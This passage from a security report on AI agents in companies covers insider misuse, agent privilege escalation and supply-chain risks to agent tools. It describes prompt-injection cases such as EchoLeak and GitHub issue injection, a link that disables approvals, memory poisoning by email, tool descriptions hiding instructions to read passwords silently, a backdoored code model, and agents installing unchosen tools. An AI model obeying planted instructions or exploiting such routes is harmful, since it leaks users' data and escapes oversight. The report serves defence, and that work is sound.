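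DTEX didn't time a person doing the same work, and somebody who knows Salesforce could probably copy a summary into an email in less than 24 minutes. The assistant left the email as a draft. DTEX acknowledges that it wasn't trying to complete a whole theft, but says such agents can find data, collect it, send it out and cover their tracks in under half an hour. In neither run, as described, did the agent cover its tracks. A DTEX employee told CyberScoop that the same process took "a couple of hours" six months earlier, but gave no data. DTEX also sells the software it recommends for detecting this activity.

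The test showed that simple requests were enough and no software flaw was needed, because the assistant worked in a browser where the user had already logged in to Salesforce. The employee could have made these requests remotely.

### More capable insiders or more of them?

The claim that agents "raise insider risk" conflates the number of misuse attempts with the expected loss from each attempt. A year's expected loss from deliberate misuse is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. The evidence so far suggests that agents can increase the share that succeed and the size of the loss. The figures that people quote do not establish whether agents also lead more employees to attempt misuse.

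DTEX cites the Ponemon Institute's 2026 report on insider risk, in which the cost of negligent insiders rose 17% in a year to $10.3 million, with unapproved AI among the main causes. That figure measures the cost of carelessness, not deliberate misuse. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) quotes the security firm Cyberhaven, which monitored 7 million workers and classified 34.8% of the data they submitted to AI tools as sensitive. This percentage measures exposure but can't distinguish thieves from conscientious employees, since, according to the paper, both now send data through the same interface.

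Court cases also provide little evidence about deliberate misuse of agents. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that he researched such devices with a workplace tool and his spouse's chatbot account. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter limits on what staff at AI companies can access, which would be sensible with or without agents. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* covers a former FBI supervisor who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to leave the country. Both cases are unproven, and in both the accused allegedly used AI for advice, not to take anything through an AI agent.

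Köbis and colleagues expect dishonest delegation to grow simply because delegation of every kind is growing. This prediction is plausible but hard to test. A company could compare confirmed cases among staff with and without agents, but it would have few cases to count, and better logging would uncover more of them even if behaviour stayed the same. For now, it is reasonable to raise the estimated damage in the threat model, leave the estimated number of attempts unchanged, and note that nobody has measured whether attempts have increased.

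### Whether agents make insiders easier to catch

There is a good case that agents make deliberate misuse by insiders easier to prove. When a person opens files directly, the records show which files they opened but not why. An agent's records can include the employee's request in their own words, every tool the agent called and everything it got back. If the company has kept the prompt, it is much harder for the employee to blame the agent. DTEX found that the messages Cowork sent to Anthropic's servers described its steps almost word for word. In another investigation, DTEX had no technical evidence tying a suspect to the servers involved, and the suspect's saved AI conversations changed the course of the case.

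This argument is sound for agents that the company hosts and logs itself, but weak for agents on an employee's own devices. In the Cowork test, DTEX's own monitoring couldn't see the instructions because the researchers typed them on a phone. An insider with a little forethought will do the same. CyberScoop notes that without prompt logs, a company may never learn whether a leak came from a malicious request or from an agent that went wrong by itself. This gap in the logs is another reason to make the approved agent the convenient one. Telling an employee's clicks from an agent's is a further problem, which the section on recording and incidents covers.

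### Separation of duties and other controls

Separation of duties is an old rule that prevents fraud by barring any single person from completing a sensitive transaction alone. If Dana, an employee, enters a new supplier, somebody else has to approve the first payment. Agents can break this rule without anyone noticing. If one of Dana's agents enters the supplier and another approves the payment, the finance system records two identities, and a check that only compares account names will pass.

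The company should therefore count an employee and their agents as one party. Dana's party includes her, every agent acting under her authority, and every agent whose instructions she can change. Whoever approves the payment must be outside that party. With delegation tokens, the system can enforce part of this rule by comparing the tokens' subjects, since the tokens for both of Dana's agents name her. For an agent with its own identity, the system has to look up who assigned the task and who can edit the agent, so the registry needs to record both.

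The approval also has to be recorded somewhere other than in Dana's request. In one task from the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, an employee claims that Finance agreed to a refund by phone, but no record of the approval exists. The model should refuse to confirm the refund, but a company shouldn't rely on it to do so. If the payment system requires an approval entered by Finance, Dana can't get the refund paid just by claiming it was approved. The rule still fails when two employees collude, or when the approver lets an agent approve every request.

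Limiting how many records an agent can read each day slows bulk theft, which gives someone time to notice it. Suppose the invoice agent needs about 40 supplier records a day and the company caps it at 200. Copying all 12,000 records would then take 60 working days instead of an afternoon. If Dana can run five agents, each with its own cap, it would take only 12 days, so the cap should apply to Dana and all her agents combined. It should also count records rather than requests, because a single request for a summary, like the one in DTEX's test, can draw on hundreds of records. A cap won't stop an employee who wants one valuable contract, and a low cap will frustrate whoever is closing the year-end accounts, so the company needs a quick way to raise it for a day with someone else's agreement.

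For shared agents, a second person should review any change to the standing instructions, tools, logging settings or reference documents, and the company should keep earlier versions, as software teams already do with code. Review works for a list of approved bank accounts, but nobody can review every Slack message that an agent might read. When such text contradicts the system the company relies on, Sadon and colleagues advise that the agent follow the system and tell the user about the conflict. A better safeguard is software that fetches bank details only from the supplier record.

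Model refusals are useful, but a company shouldn't rely on them. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions, general reminders about honesty had little effect on most models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition that named the exact task and was automatically added to the end of the user's message. A company can add such prohibitions for a few known frauds, such as changing an invoice date, but not for ones it hasn't thought of. An insider can also split a theft into steps that each look like ordinary work, such as searching for contracts, summarising them and drafting an email, so the model may have no reason to refuse.

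### When an employee leaves

Most companies have a routine for collecting the laptop and closing the login. They need to add the agents to it.

1. List every agent the leaver owned, could instruct or could edit. The registry's owner field gives only the first of these.
2. Disable the agents that worked for them alone. Give the others a new owner, who decides whether the company still needs them.
3. Cancel the tokens, keys and app permissions they created, and replace any shared password or key that they or their agents could read.
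4. Check scheduled jobs and mail-forwarding rules, including those an agent set up.
5. Compare each shared agent they could edit with a version from before they had a reason to resent the company.
6. Keep the logs, which a quick deletion of the agent might destroy.

An employee who plans to leave can collect documents for weeks before giving notice. DTEX lists a rise in AI queries and data access among the signs that a departing employee may be taking data, but the same rise could equally come from someone writing handover notes. When the company dismisses someone, it should cancel their credentials during the meeting. It can cut off an agent it never knew about only by cancelling the credential that agent uses, and it can't take back data already sent to a personal account.

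### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Several of these controls work better if the company reads what employees type to their agents. But people put things in prompts that they wouldn't put in a work email, such as a question about a diagnosis, a draft complaint about a manager, or the start of a report to a regulator. In the simulation by Taraz and colleagues, the agents read private messages about harassment as a routine part of dividing up the work.

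Monitoring also tends to spread beyond its first purpose. DTEX's advice on agents lists "time theft", meaning employees letting an agent do their work, among the problems that monitoring could reveal. A company that buys such a tool to catch data thieves can also use it to check who is working. Staff who realise this will move their questions to their phones, where the company can't see any of their prompts, including dangerous ones. Whoever can read everyone's prompts also becomes an insider with unusual access. In Rivasseau's scenario, the chief executive already knew about the whistleblower, and the surveillance agent gave him a way to have the messages deleted.

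A reasonable compromise is to record prompts on the company's own agents but leave them unread by default. Routine monitoring would use the tool calls, the number of records read and the destinations of any messages, which are enough to detect 12,000 supplier records being sent to a private address. Reading the prompts would require a specific suspicion and the agreement of two people from different departments, at least one of them outside the employee's chain of command. The company should tell staff about the monitoring, delete old prompts on a fixed schedule and check local employment law before it starts. This approach will miss some schemes that only the wording of the prompts would have revealed.

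## Tracing how an agent is hijacked or gains too much access

An employee who gets an agent to open a file they can't open themselves has gained access the company never granted, which security teams call privilege escalation. An outsider can do the same by hijacking an employee's agent. The data-flow diagram shows where this could happen if it records authority as well as data.

1. Choose an arrow that carries text or a request. Write down who could have written it and what that person may do on their own.
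2. Follow the arrow to the first program that acts on it, and write down whose credentials the program uses.
3. Mark the spot if those credentials allow more than the writer could do alone.
4. Look for a check that compares the writer's rights with the action. Count it only if ordinary software enforces it, because an attacker may talk a model out of an instruction.
5. Follow the result to everyone who can read it, and into the agent's saved notes.

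Diagrams often lack arrows for the things that can start an agent or change its settings, such as an edit screen, a web link or another program in the same browser. Attackers could have used each of these in one of the cases below.

### Outside text steers an agent that has an employee's access

The best-known way to hijack an agent is prompt injection. An outsider writes text that causes the agent to use an employee's access to collect private information and send it where the outsider can read it.

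EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mail and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and a later search could pick up that email alongside confidential documents. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended form of earlier attacks that put private data into a web address, as the mail summariser could, and steal it when somebody clicks the link. EchoLeak didn't need a click, because the address could belong to an image that loaded automatically.

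Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* lists several defences that the attack had to get past, including the classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed links. The attacker could reach anything Copilot had gathered to answer the question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The magazine also reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

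The GitHub exploit of the same year was simpler. GitHub's official tool server lets an agent work with a developer's code repositories. On a public repository, anyone can post an "issue", which is normally a bug report. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which a developer asks an agent to look at the open issues, one of which contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, reads the developer's private repositories and publishes what it finds in a proposed change to the public one. The leak includes the names of private projects, the developer's salary and a plan to move to South America.

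According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works through the user's account. Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the developer could have stopped the agent. Invariant Labs suspects that many people choose "Always Allow" instead.

GitHub couldn't patch this on its server, because the server's code had no bug. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting each session to one of them. It sells software that enforces such rules, but the advice can be followed without it. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys. This blocks a common and damaging kind of leak, but it would probably have missed what leaked in the demonstration,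 because a salary doesn't look like a password.

In ChatGPT's workspace agent builder, the outside text arrived in a link. The builder lets employees describe an agent in plain language and connect it to their mail, files and chat. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that a link could contain the description and that the builder acted on it as soon as the page opened. The victim had to be logged in, have access to the builder and have already connected at least one service. After a single click, the builder created an agent, attached the connected services, turned off approval for actions in Outlook and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. The attacker could then email the agent new tasks and receive the results by email.

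In further tests, Zenity Labs had the agent search for valuable material. It found a term sheet for an acquisition, a board presentation, a staff list with pay details, and passwords that people had posted in Slack. It also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.

OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it on 4 June 2026. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the fix removed the part of the link that carried the prompt, and that there was no sign of abuse. Zenity had also identified a second cause: the same plain-language instructions could switch off the approvals. A company that uses any agent builder should check for this second problem itself. Approval settings should be on a separate screen where only a person can change them.

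Another program can also steer an agent. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. July research by Manifold Security found that the assistant never checked whether the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) says that any extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) specifies that the extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai. It could then start tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc. Users still see an approval box by default, but they see nothing if they have switched on "Act without asking".

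Anthropic had already restricted outside programs to the fixed list of tasks in May. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), this limited the tasks a program could request but did not restrict which programs could request them. TechRadar reports that Anthropic classed a related finding as informational, arguing that only its own systems create the setting involved. In July the forged click still worked in the current release, eight versions after Manifold's report.

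The weakness extends beyond Anthropic. In September, the researcher Gal Weizman showed that a malicious extension could take over AI assistants in five browser environments, including Chrome and Edge. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Google and Microsoft have issued patches. Companies can reduce this risk by allowing only approved extensions in any browser that runs an agent.

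### A shared agent serves people who lack its rights

If an agent has more access than the person using it, that person can get restricted information without tricking the model. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and can read all of the company's source code. A user with no access to a repository can get its contents by asking the agent.

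Suppose Omar, who works in sales, wants to know how the company calculates discounts for its largest customers. The formula is in a file in a private repository, and the code host, the system that stores the repositories, would block him from opening it. He asks the company-wide agent to explain the file instead.

| Step | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Omar sends his request through the company chat | Is he an employee? | Yes |
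| 2. The agent's program passes his words to the model | Nothing. His name is lost here, or continues only as text | Goes ahead |
| 3. The model asks to use the file-reading tool | May this agent use the tool? | Yes |
| 4. The tool presents the agent's own token to the code host | May the agent read this repository? | Yes |
| 5. The code host returns the file, and the model summarises it | Nothing | Goes ahead |
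| 6. The agent sends the summary to Omar | Is this the person who asked? | Yes |

Every check passes, but none covers whether Omar may read the repository. The code host should check this at step 4, because it keeps the current list of who may read what, and this is the last moment before the file leaves it. But it can't, because the token identifies only the agent. To fix this, the program should obtain a delegation token at step 2 that identifies both Omar and the agent. The code host can then apply the intersection rule and refuse the request.

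Other checks are easier to add, but they leave gaps. Companies could tell the model not to reveal code to people who lack access, but the model doesn't have the access list, and Omar could claim to be on it. They could scan the answers for confidential code, but a scanner won't recognise a formula that the model has explained in its own words. Restricting the agent to developers would keep Omar out, but developers could still get code from projects they don't have access to.

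An agent can also bypass a correct check at step 4 by reading a copy of the file's contents. Many agents search an index that the company built in advance, so the code host receives no request when somebody asks a question. The index has to store each document's access list, keep it current and apply it to every search. Saved notes create the same problem. If the agent explains the formula to a developer on Monday and keeps a summary in memory that all users share, Omar can get the formula on Tuesday without the agent opening the repository.

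Omar may have meant no harm and might not even know the file is off limits, but a thief with his password would know exactly what to ask for. Delegation limits the thief to what Omar can read, rather than everything the agent can read. Goel also recommends tokens of this kind.

Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building chatbots and voice agents, had flaws of this type. The security firm Tenable found that some Dialogflow CX tools ran under a service identity with broad permissions across Google Cloud. Someone who could edit an agent's tools could use that identity to run cloud programs that they had no right to run themselves. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's vulnerability database, records a similar flaw that let developers who could edit an agent's webhooks, its connections to outside services, raise their access from that one agent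 to the whole project. Google fixed this flaw on its own servers in February 2025.

### Harmless permissions combine into a harmful one

An access review usually checks permissions one at a time, so it may approve permissions that are dangerous together. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can export data to a temporary file and send email. Both actions are routine, but an attacker can steal the data by getting the agent to export it and then email the file.

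The number of permission combinations grows quickly. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds 10 more. A reviewer can shorten the job by sorting permissions into three groups: those that read private data, those that send data out, and those that change what another program will later read or run. Any permission in the last two groups is worth comparing with the rest.

Permissions that let data out are easy to miss. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent published the data without sending a message, by proposing a change to a public repository. In EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to leak data. For each permission, a reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone outside the company could see that the agent had used it, and what they would see.

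Combining data can do as much harm as combining actions, as in the earlier example of the travel invoices and the directors' calendars. The agent that Zenity Labs forged searched mail, shared files and chat as one collection, and mapped the company's staff, projects and recurring meetings after a single emailed request.

Even a careful review can be out of date within weeks. PromptArmor, whose study is also among the four The Next Web covers, tracked 2,517 connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. In six weeks, 931 of them changed, and vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already in use. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. PromptArmor measured changes and didn't demonstrate an attack, so The Next Web's headline about four teams breaking agents slightly overstates the research.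 But the finding does mean that an approved agent can gain a dangerous combination of tools without anyone at the company changing it.

*AgentGuardian* proposes to control the order of an agent's actions. The software watches the agent during a trial period, learns which tool calls normally follow one another, and then blocks or reports other sequences. This would catch the export followed by an email if that sequence had not occurred during the trial. It would help less with the invoice agent, which normally reads private records and then sends email. For that agent, the company would have to rely on the proposal's limits on the values in each call, such as the recipient's address.

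### A weak agent gets a stronger one to act

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to act through a program that has it. Goel describes a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The agent can't access the live system directly, but it can edit scripts and start the release pipeline, the automated process that tests and installs new code. The pipeline has its own credentials for the live system. An attacker plants an instruction in a comment on a proposed code change, the agent follows it, and the pipeline releases the attacker's code, all without the agent leaving the sandbox.

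Before accepting a request, the pipeline should check whether the party that started this chain may release code, which it currently doesn't do. Confirming that the request came from one of the company's agents isn't enough.

The same thing can happen between two AI agents. The earlier rule that permissions may only narrow at each step works if the second agent receives a token derived from the first agent's token. But agents often pass on work through a support ticket, a shared folder or a chat message. The second agent then acts under its own identity, and the first agent's limits don't apply. On the diagram, these handovers appear as arrows that have no credential written on them and lead into a powerful agent. They are worth looking for even in a company that has set up delegation well.

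An attacker can also use an agent with less access to reach agents with more access that share its infrastructure. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX that an attacker could exploit with permission to edit a single agent. The service lets developers add short pieces of code to an agent, and it ran the code from all such agents in a project in one shared environment. A file in that environment handled all the code, and any developer's code could overwrite it.

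Someone who replaced the file would control every agent in the project that used this feature. They could read whole conversations, including any payment details users had typed, and make an agent ask them for their passwords. They could then restore the original code in the agent they had edited, and the customer would see nothing wrong. Google's logs didn't record the change to the shared file.

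Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a full one in June. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw. Customers could have limited who edited each agent, but they couldn't see or change the shared environment, so someone trusted with a minor chatbot could have taken over the one that handled payments.

Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, found a related problem in Google's Vertex AI, another service for running agents. The default permissions were broad enough that one compromised agent gained privileged access to data in the customer's project and to restricted source code in one of Google's own projects.

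### Poisoned memory carries an instruction into later sessions

An instruction planted in an agent's saved notes outlasts the session. The agent later loads it as prior knowledge, and by then the text it came from may no longer exist.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests this with a single email. The attacker has one attempt and doesn't know how the victim's agent is set up, so the researchers built a system that writes emails likely to work across many setups. It scores each email on whether the agent saves the false memory, whether the agent's reply gives this away, and whether the memory affects a later answer. The later answer comes in a new session, when the user asks an ordinary question and no email is present, so a filter that inspects only incoming mail would find nothing at that point.

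The Next Web reports that the emails passed normal spam filters and that, in more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's text without warning the user. The note planted in the invoice agent might be a new rule about which supplier queries the agent can skip. Dana would see invoices going through without a query and have no reason to connect this with an email from last month.

Unit 42 demonstrated a version that starts with a web page, using an agent built on Amazon Bedrock. According to Automation Switch, the agent visited a page the attacker controlled, saved instructions from it, and in a later session sent the user's booking details to an outside site. Bedrock can keep such memories for up to 365 days. The researchers had switched off Amazon's optional guardrails, which Amazon said would have prevented the attack. Unit 42 agrees that it didn't find a vulnerability in the platform.

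The missing check should happen when the agent saves a note. Software can record where each note came from, and the agent can ask the user before saving anything based on outside text. On the diagram, a note derived from a supplier's email should keep the email's highlighting, however many sessions later the agent reads it. Recording the origin also makes an attack easier to trace. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* argues that the delay makes tracing nearly impossible, but that is true mainly of agents that don't record their sources. Cleaning up after an attack requires deleting both the note and the email.

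### Laboratory demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers carried out all of the attacks described so far, mostly on accounts and systems they had set up for the purpose. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is correct in the sense that Copilot was a product on sale, but it doesn't mean that a criminal used the exploit.

A report of no known attacks is more reassuring when it comes from someone who could have noticed one. Microsoft runs Copilot and could search its records before saying that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. Varonis' statement that it knows of no attacks on Dialogflow is weaker evidence, since its research showed that an attacker would have left little trace.

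Companies already use memory poisoning outside the laboratory to advertise. Microsoft (2026) found a growing number of attempts to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants, some of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. According to AlgeriaTech, Microsoft's researchers looked at 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many assistants changed their recommendations. An employee who asks an agent to compare suppliers could still get an answer that one of the suppliers has influenced, and the same technique would work for an attacker with more harmful aims.

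### Ordinary access-control bugs or something new?

Most of this is arguably familiar. Goel argues that many of the risks come from tools with too much privilege and credentials agents inherit from their surroundings, rather than from a new kind of vulnerability. Several cases fit this view. INCIBE filed the Dialogflow webhook flaw under improper privilege management, a category that security teams used long before AI agents. Zenity compares the ChatGPT link to cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a page makes the user's browser send a request the user never intended. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack in the Varonis case didn't involve the model.

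A small experiment by Goel also supports this view, since measures that limited access worked better than filtering out planted instructions. An agent running on GPT-5.1 leaked credentials in all ten runs when they were available in its environment, and in none after Goel removed them. Checking pipeline scripts against a policy before they ran also reduced unsafe runs from ten to zero, while filtering reduced them only from nine to five. Ten runs of an invented scenario can't show how often agents behave unsafely at a real company, and some agents need the credentials to do their jobs.

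The Next Web takes the argument furthest, saying that the model works as intended in all four of its cases and that the failure lies in whatever surrounds it. This is true of the forged click, but not of the poisoned email, where the model saved a stranger's text as a fact. It is even less true of the remaining case, in which the model itself was the problem. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep took an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, and trained it on ten tainted examples in about an hour for less than £75. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to prompts that weren't in its training data.

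Those who see these threats as new can point to EchoLeak, in which Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the employee needed that access. An email can redirect ordinary software only through a bug that somebody can find and fix. Zhang and colleagues add that individually harmless actions can form a dangerous chain, that instructions can lie dormant in memory until after the safety filters have run, and that groups of agents can fail in ways that examining each agent separately wouldn't reveal.

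Both views are right about different parts of the chain. The way in is often new, because a model can mistake any text for an order. After that, the problem is usually an old one, where the program has more authority than the task requires and nothing checks its action against the rights of whoever requested it. Better permissions, meaning limits set in advance on what an account or program may read, change or send, would have helped more in some cases than in others.

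| Case | Would better permissions alone have stopped it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and the company-wide agent | Yes | The code host would refuse a request made on Omar's behalf |
| EchoLeak | No | Copilot used access that the employee needed, so narrower permissions would only have reduced the loss |
| GitHub tool server | Yes, at a cost | An agent limited to the public repository has nothing private to leak, but it can't do work that spans repositories |
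| Dialogflow CX shared environment | Yes, but only Google could set them | Code from one agent should not have been able to overwrite a file that all of them used |
| ChatGPT agent builder | Partly | If the builder couldn't turn off approvals, a person would still have had to approve outgoing email, but the link would still have created an agent |
| Claude for Chrome | Partly | A company can keep other extensions away from claude.ai, but the assistant should also check that a click is real |
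| False memory planted by email | Partly | An agent that can't save notes while reading outside mail is safe from this attack, but it also forgets useful facts from that mail |
| Poisoned open-weight model | No | The model had permission to write code and wrote bad code |
| Changing connectors | Yes | New tools can stay switched off until somebody approves them |

Permissions are therefore the place to start, particularly for shared agents, where the fix is well understood and the model's behaviour hardly matters. Restricting permissions is least useful for a personal assistant like Copilot, which is valuable because it can read everything its user can. For such an assistant, the company has to concentrate on stopping data from leaving, by blocking images and links that lead to unfamiliar sites and restricting who can receive the assistant's messages.

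## Vetting the tools, plugins and services an agent depends on

A company that narrows an agent's permissions can still lose data through the software that uses them, because outside developers wrote most of it. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches an organisation through software or services it depends on. An attacker who controls the invoice agent's email tool doesn't need to trick the agent with a forged invoice.

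### Mapping the dependencies

Each agent's registry entry already has a field for installed tools. For vetting, the company has to extend it to cover everything outsiders supply.

| Dependency | Example for the invoice agent | What an attacker who controls it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | A language model on the provider's servers | Every document sent to the model, and influence over every action it proposes |
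| Agent software | The program that runs the model and its tools | The stored credentials, and the ability to skip approvals |
| Tool server | A program that sends email for the agent | Everything that passes through the tool, and the access of the account it uses |
| Skill or plugin | Instructions for matching invoices to orders | Influence over the agent whenever it loads the skill, and often the ability to run code on the employee's computer |
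| Code package | A library that reads PDF files | Whatever the program that loads it can do |
| Vendor holding access tokens | A scheduling service connected to Dana's mailbox | The data those tokens open, without touching the company's own computers |

The result is a component inventory, which software firms call a software bill of materials. It should record each component's publisher, exact version and fingerprint, and where the copy came from. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. For a tool that runs on someone else's server, the company can record the tool's web address and keep a copy of its description.

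An inventory helps people quickly find every copy of a component version that is reported to be malicious, but it doesn't show whether a component is safe. It also goes out of date quickly, because many components fetch others. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces. Of the 2,871 that declared a dependency, 2,830 left at least one without a fixed version, so the same skill could install different code later.

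### How agent tools differ from ordinary packages

Ordinary code packages are dangerous because they usually run with the access of whoever installs them. Agent tools share this problem and have others of their own.

A tool server sends the model a plain-language description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when to call the tool and what values to supply. If a description contains a strange instruction, the model may obey it, as it may obey one in an invoice, whereas a programmer who found the same instruction in a package's documentation could ignore it. The risk is greater with a skill because its main file consists of instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that skills start with the user's privileges, so an attacker who writes a malicious skill doesn't need to break in.

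Tools can also change after someone has approved them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning they had a new description or destination under the same identifiers. Most of those servers had new descriptions, which is often harmless. But 370 had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify the agents that use them. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. The registry also doesn't record the descriptions of individual tools, so it can't be used to detect changes to them.

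Agents sometimes install tools that no employee chose. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned tool servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious unpatched flaws.

### Lookalike packages

The simplest attack is to publish something under a name that people will mistake for the real one. In June 2026, somebody uploaded a package called mcp-server-postgres to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The official tool server for the Postgres database has a similar name, but with its publisher's prefix. When someone installed the lookalike, it sent their computer's name, the folder they were working in and a few technical details to an outside address.

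The uploader described the package as a "canary" for research into mistaken installations. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes a warning to treat any computer that installed the package as fully compromised. The warning is harsh for what the code reportedly collected, but the installer could have taken much more, and the victim had no way of knowing that it belonged to a researcher.

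The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a criminal attack from December. The fake servers posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware on Windows before the agent made its first tool call. An employee could not have prevented the infection by reading approval requests carefully, because the malware ran before the first request appeared.

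Attackers can produce lookalike skills in bulk. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, and one actor was responsible for 54.1% of them, using templates to impersonate well-known brands.

### postmark-mcp: a working tool that began copying email

Postmark is a service that companies use to send messages such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, its owner had a tool server for it on GitHub but hadn't published one on npm. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), another developer uploaded a working package named postmark-mcp to npm on 15 September, using Postmark's own code.

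Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email an agent sent through the tool. The other recipients couldn't see the extra address, and the tool reported to the agent that it had sent the message as usual. Narrower permissions would hardly have helped, because the tool needed permission to send email.

The security firm Koi noticed the change with its monitoring software and made it public on 25 September. Koi wrote to the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working. Postmark said it was not involved and told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

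Reports of the case often give the number of victims as 300 organisations, which is an estimate.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | Measured before npm lost the package, as the email company Paubox reports |
| About 1,500 downloads a week | Cited by Koi |
| About 300 organisations | Koi's assumption that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use |
| 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day | Koi's further assumption that each organisation sent 10 to 50 |

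Even the measured figure includes downloads of the clean versions, and npm also counts repeat installations and automated downloads, so the figure isn't a count of victims. Koi calls its own figures a guess.

Koi also presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over 15 clean versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. By ThaiCERT's dates, this one turned after two days. Checking the date of the first upload would have shown a company that the package had no history, despite its impressive number of versions.

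Attackers have also used the slower version of this attack. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers cloning skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

### Instructions hidden in descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description, for example to read a file of passwords before each call and not mention it. The employee may see only the tool's name. The attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool, because the description enters the model's input as soon as somebody connects the server and can affect how the model uses other tools.

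Kraishan found no tool poisoning in the source code of 14,353 servers, although security researchers have discussed the attack a great deal. The scan looked for wording like that in published demonstrations and would have missed disguised versions, so it doesn't rule the attack out. Liu and colleagues did find malicious skills in public registries. Some worked mainly by manipulating the agent through written instructions, and others used code to steal credentials. A reviewer short of time should therefore read the skills first.

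Sometimes the harmful instructions are stored outside the package. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a test skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. The page was harmless during the review, and AIR changed it afterwards. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's account, reached 26,000 agents. AIR sells security products, so the number deserves some caution. The method is better supported, since *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the submission, the review and the file on GitHub.

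### Stolen publishing credentials

An attacker who can publish as a tool's real developer doesn't need to make a lookalike. On 13 July 2025, an attacker added code to the public repository of the Visual Studio Code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the change to an access token in Amazon's build system that had broader permissions than it needed. Amazon's release process then included the code in version 1.84.0.

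JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code was written to start the AI agent with a prompt telling it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error by the attacker had prevented the code from running and that no customer's environment had changed. The million installs therefore indicate only how many people could have received the bad version.

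The February 2026 compromise of Cline, another coding agent, began with the kind of hijacking described in the previous section. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands.
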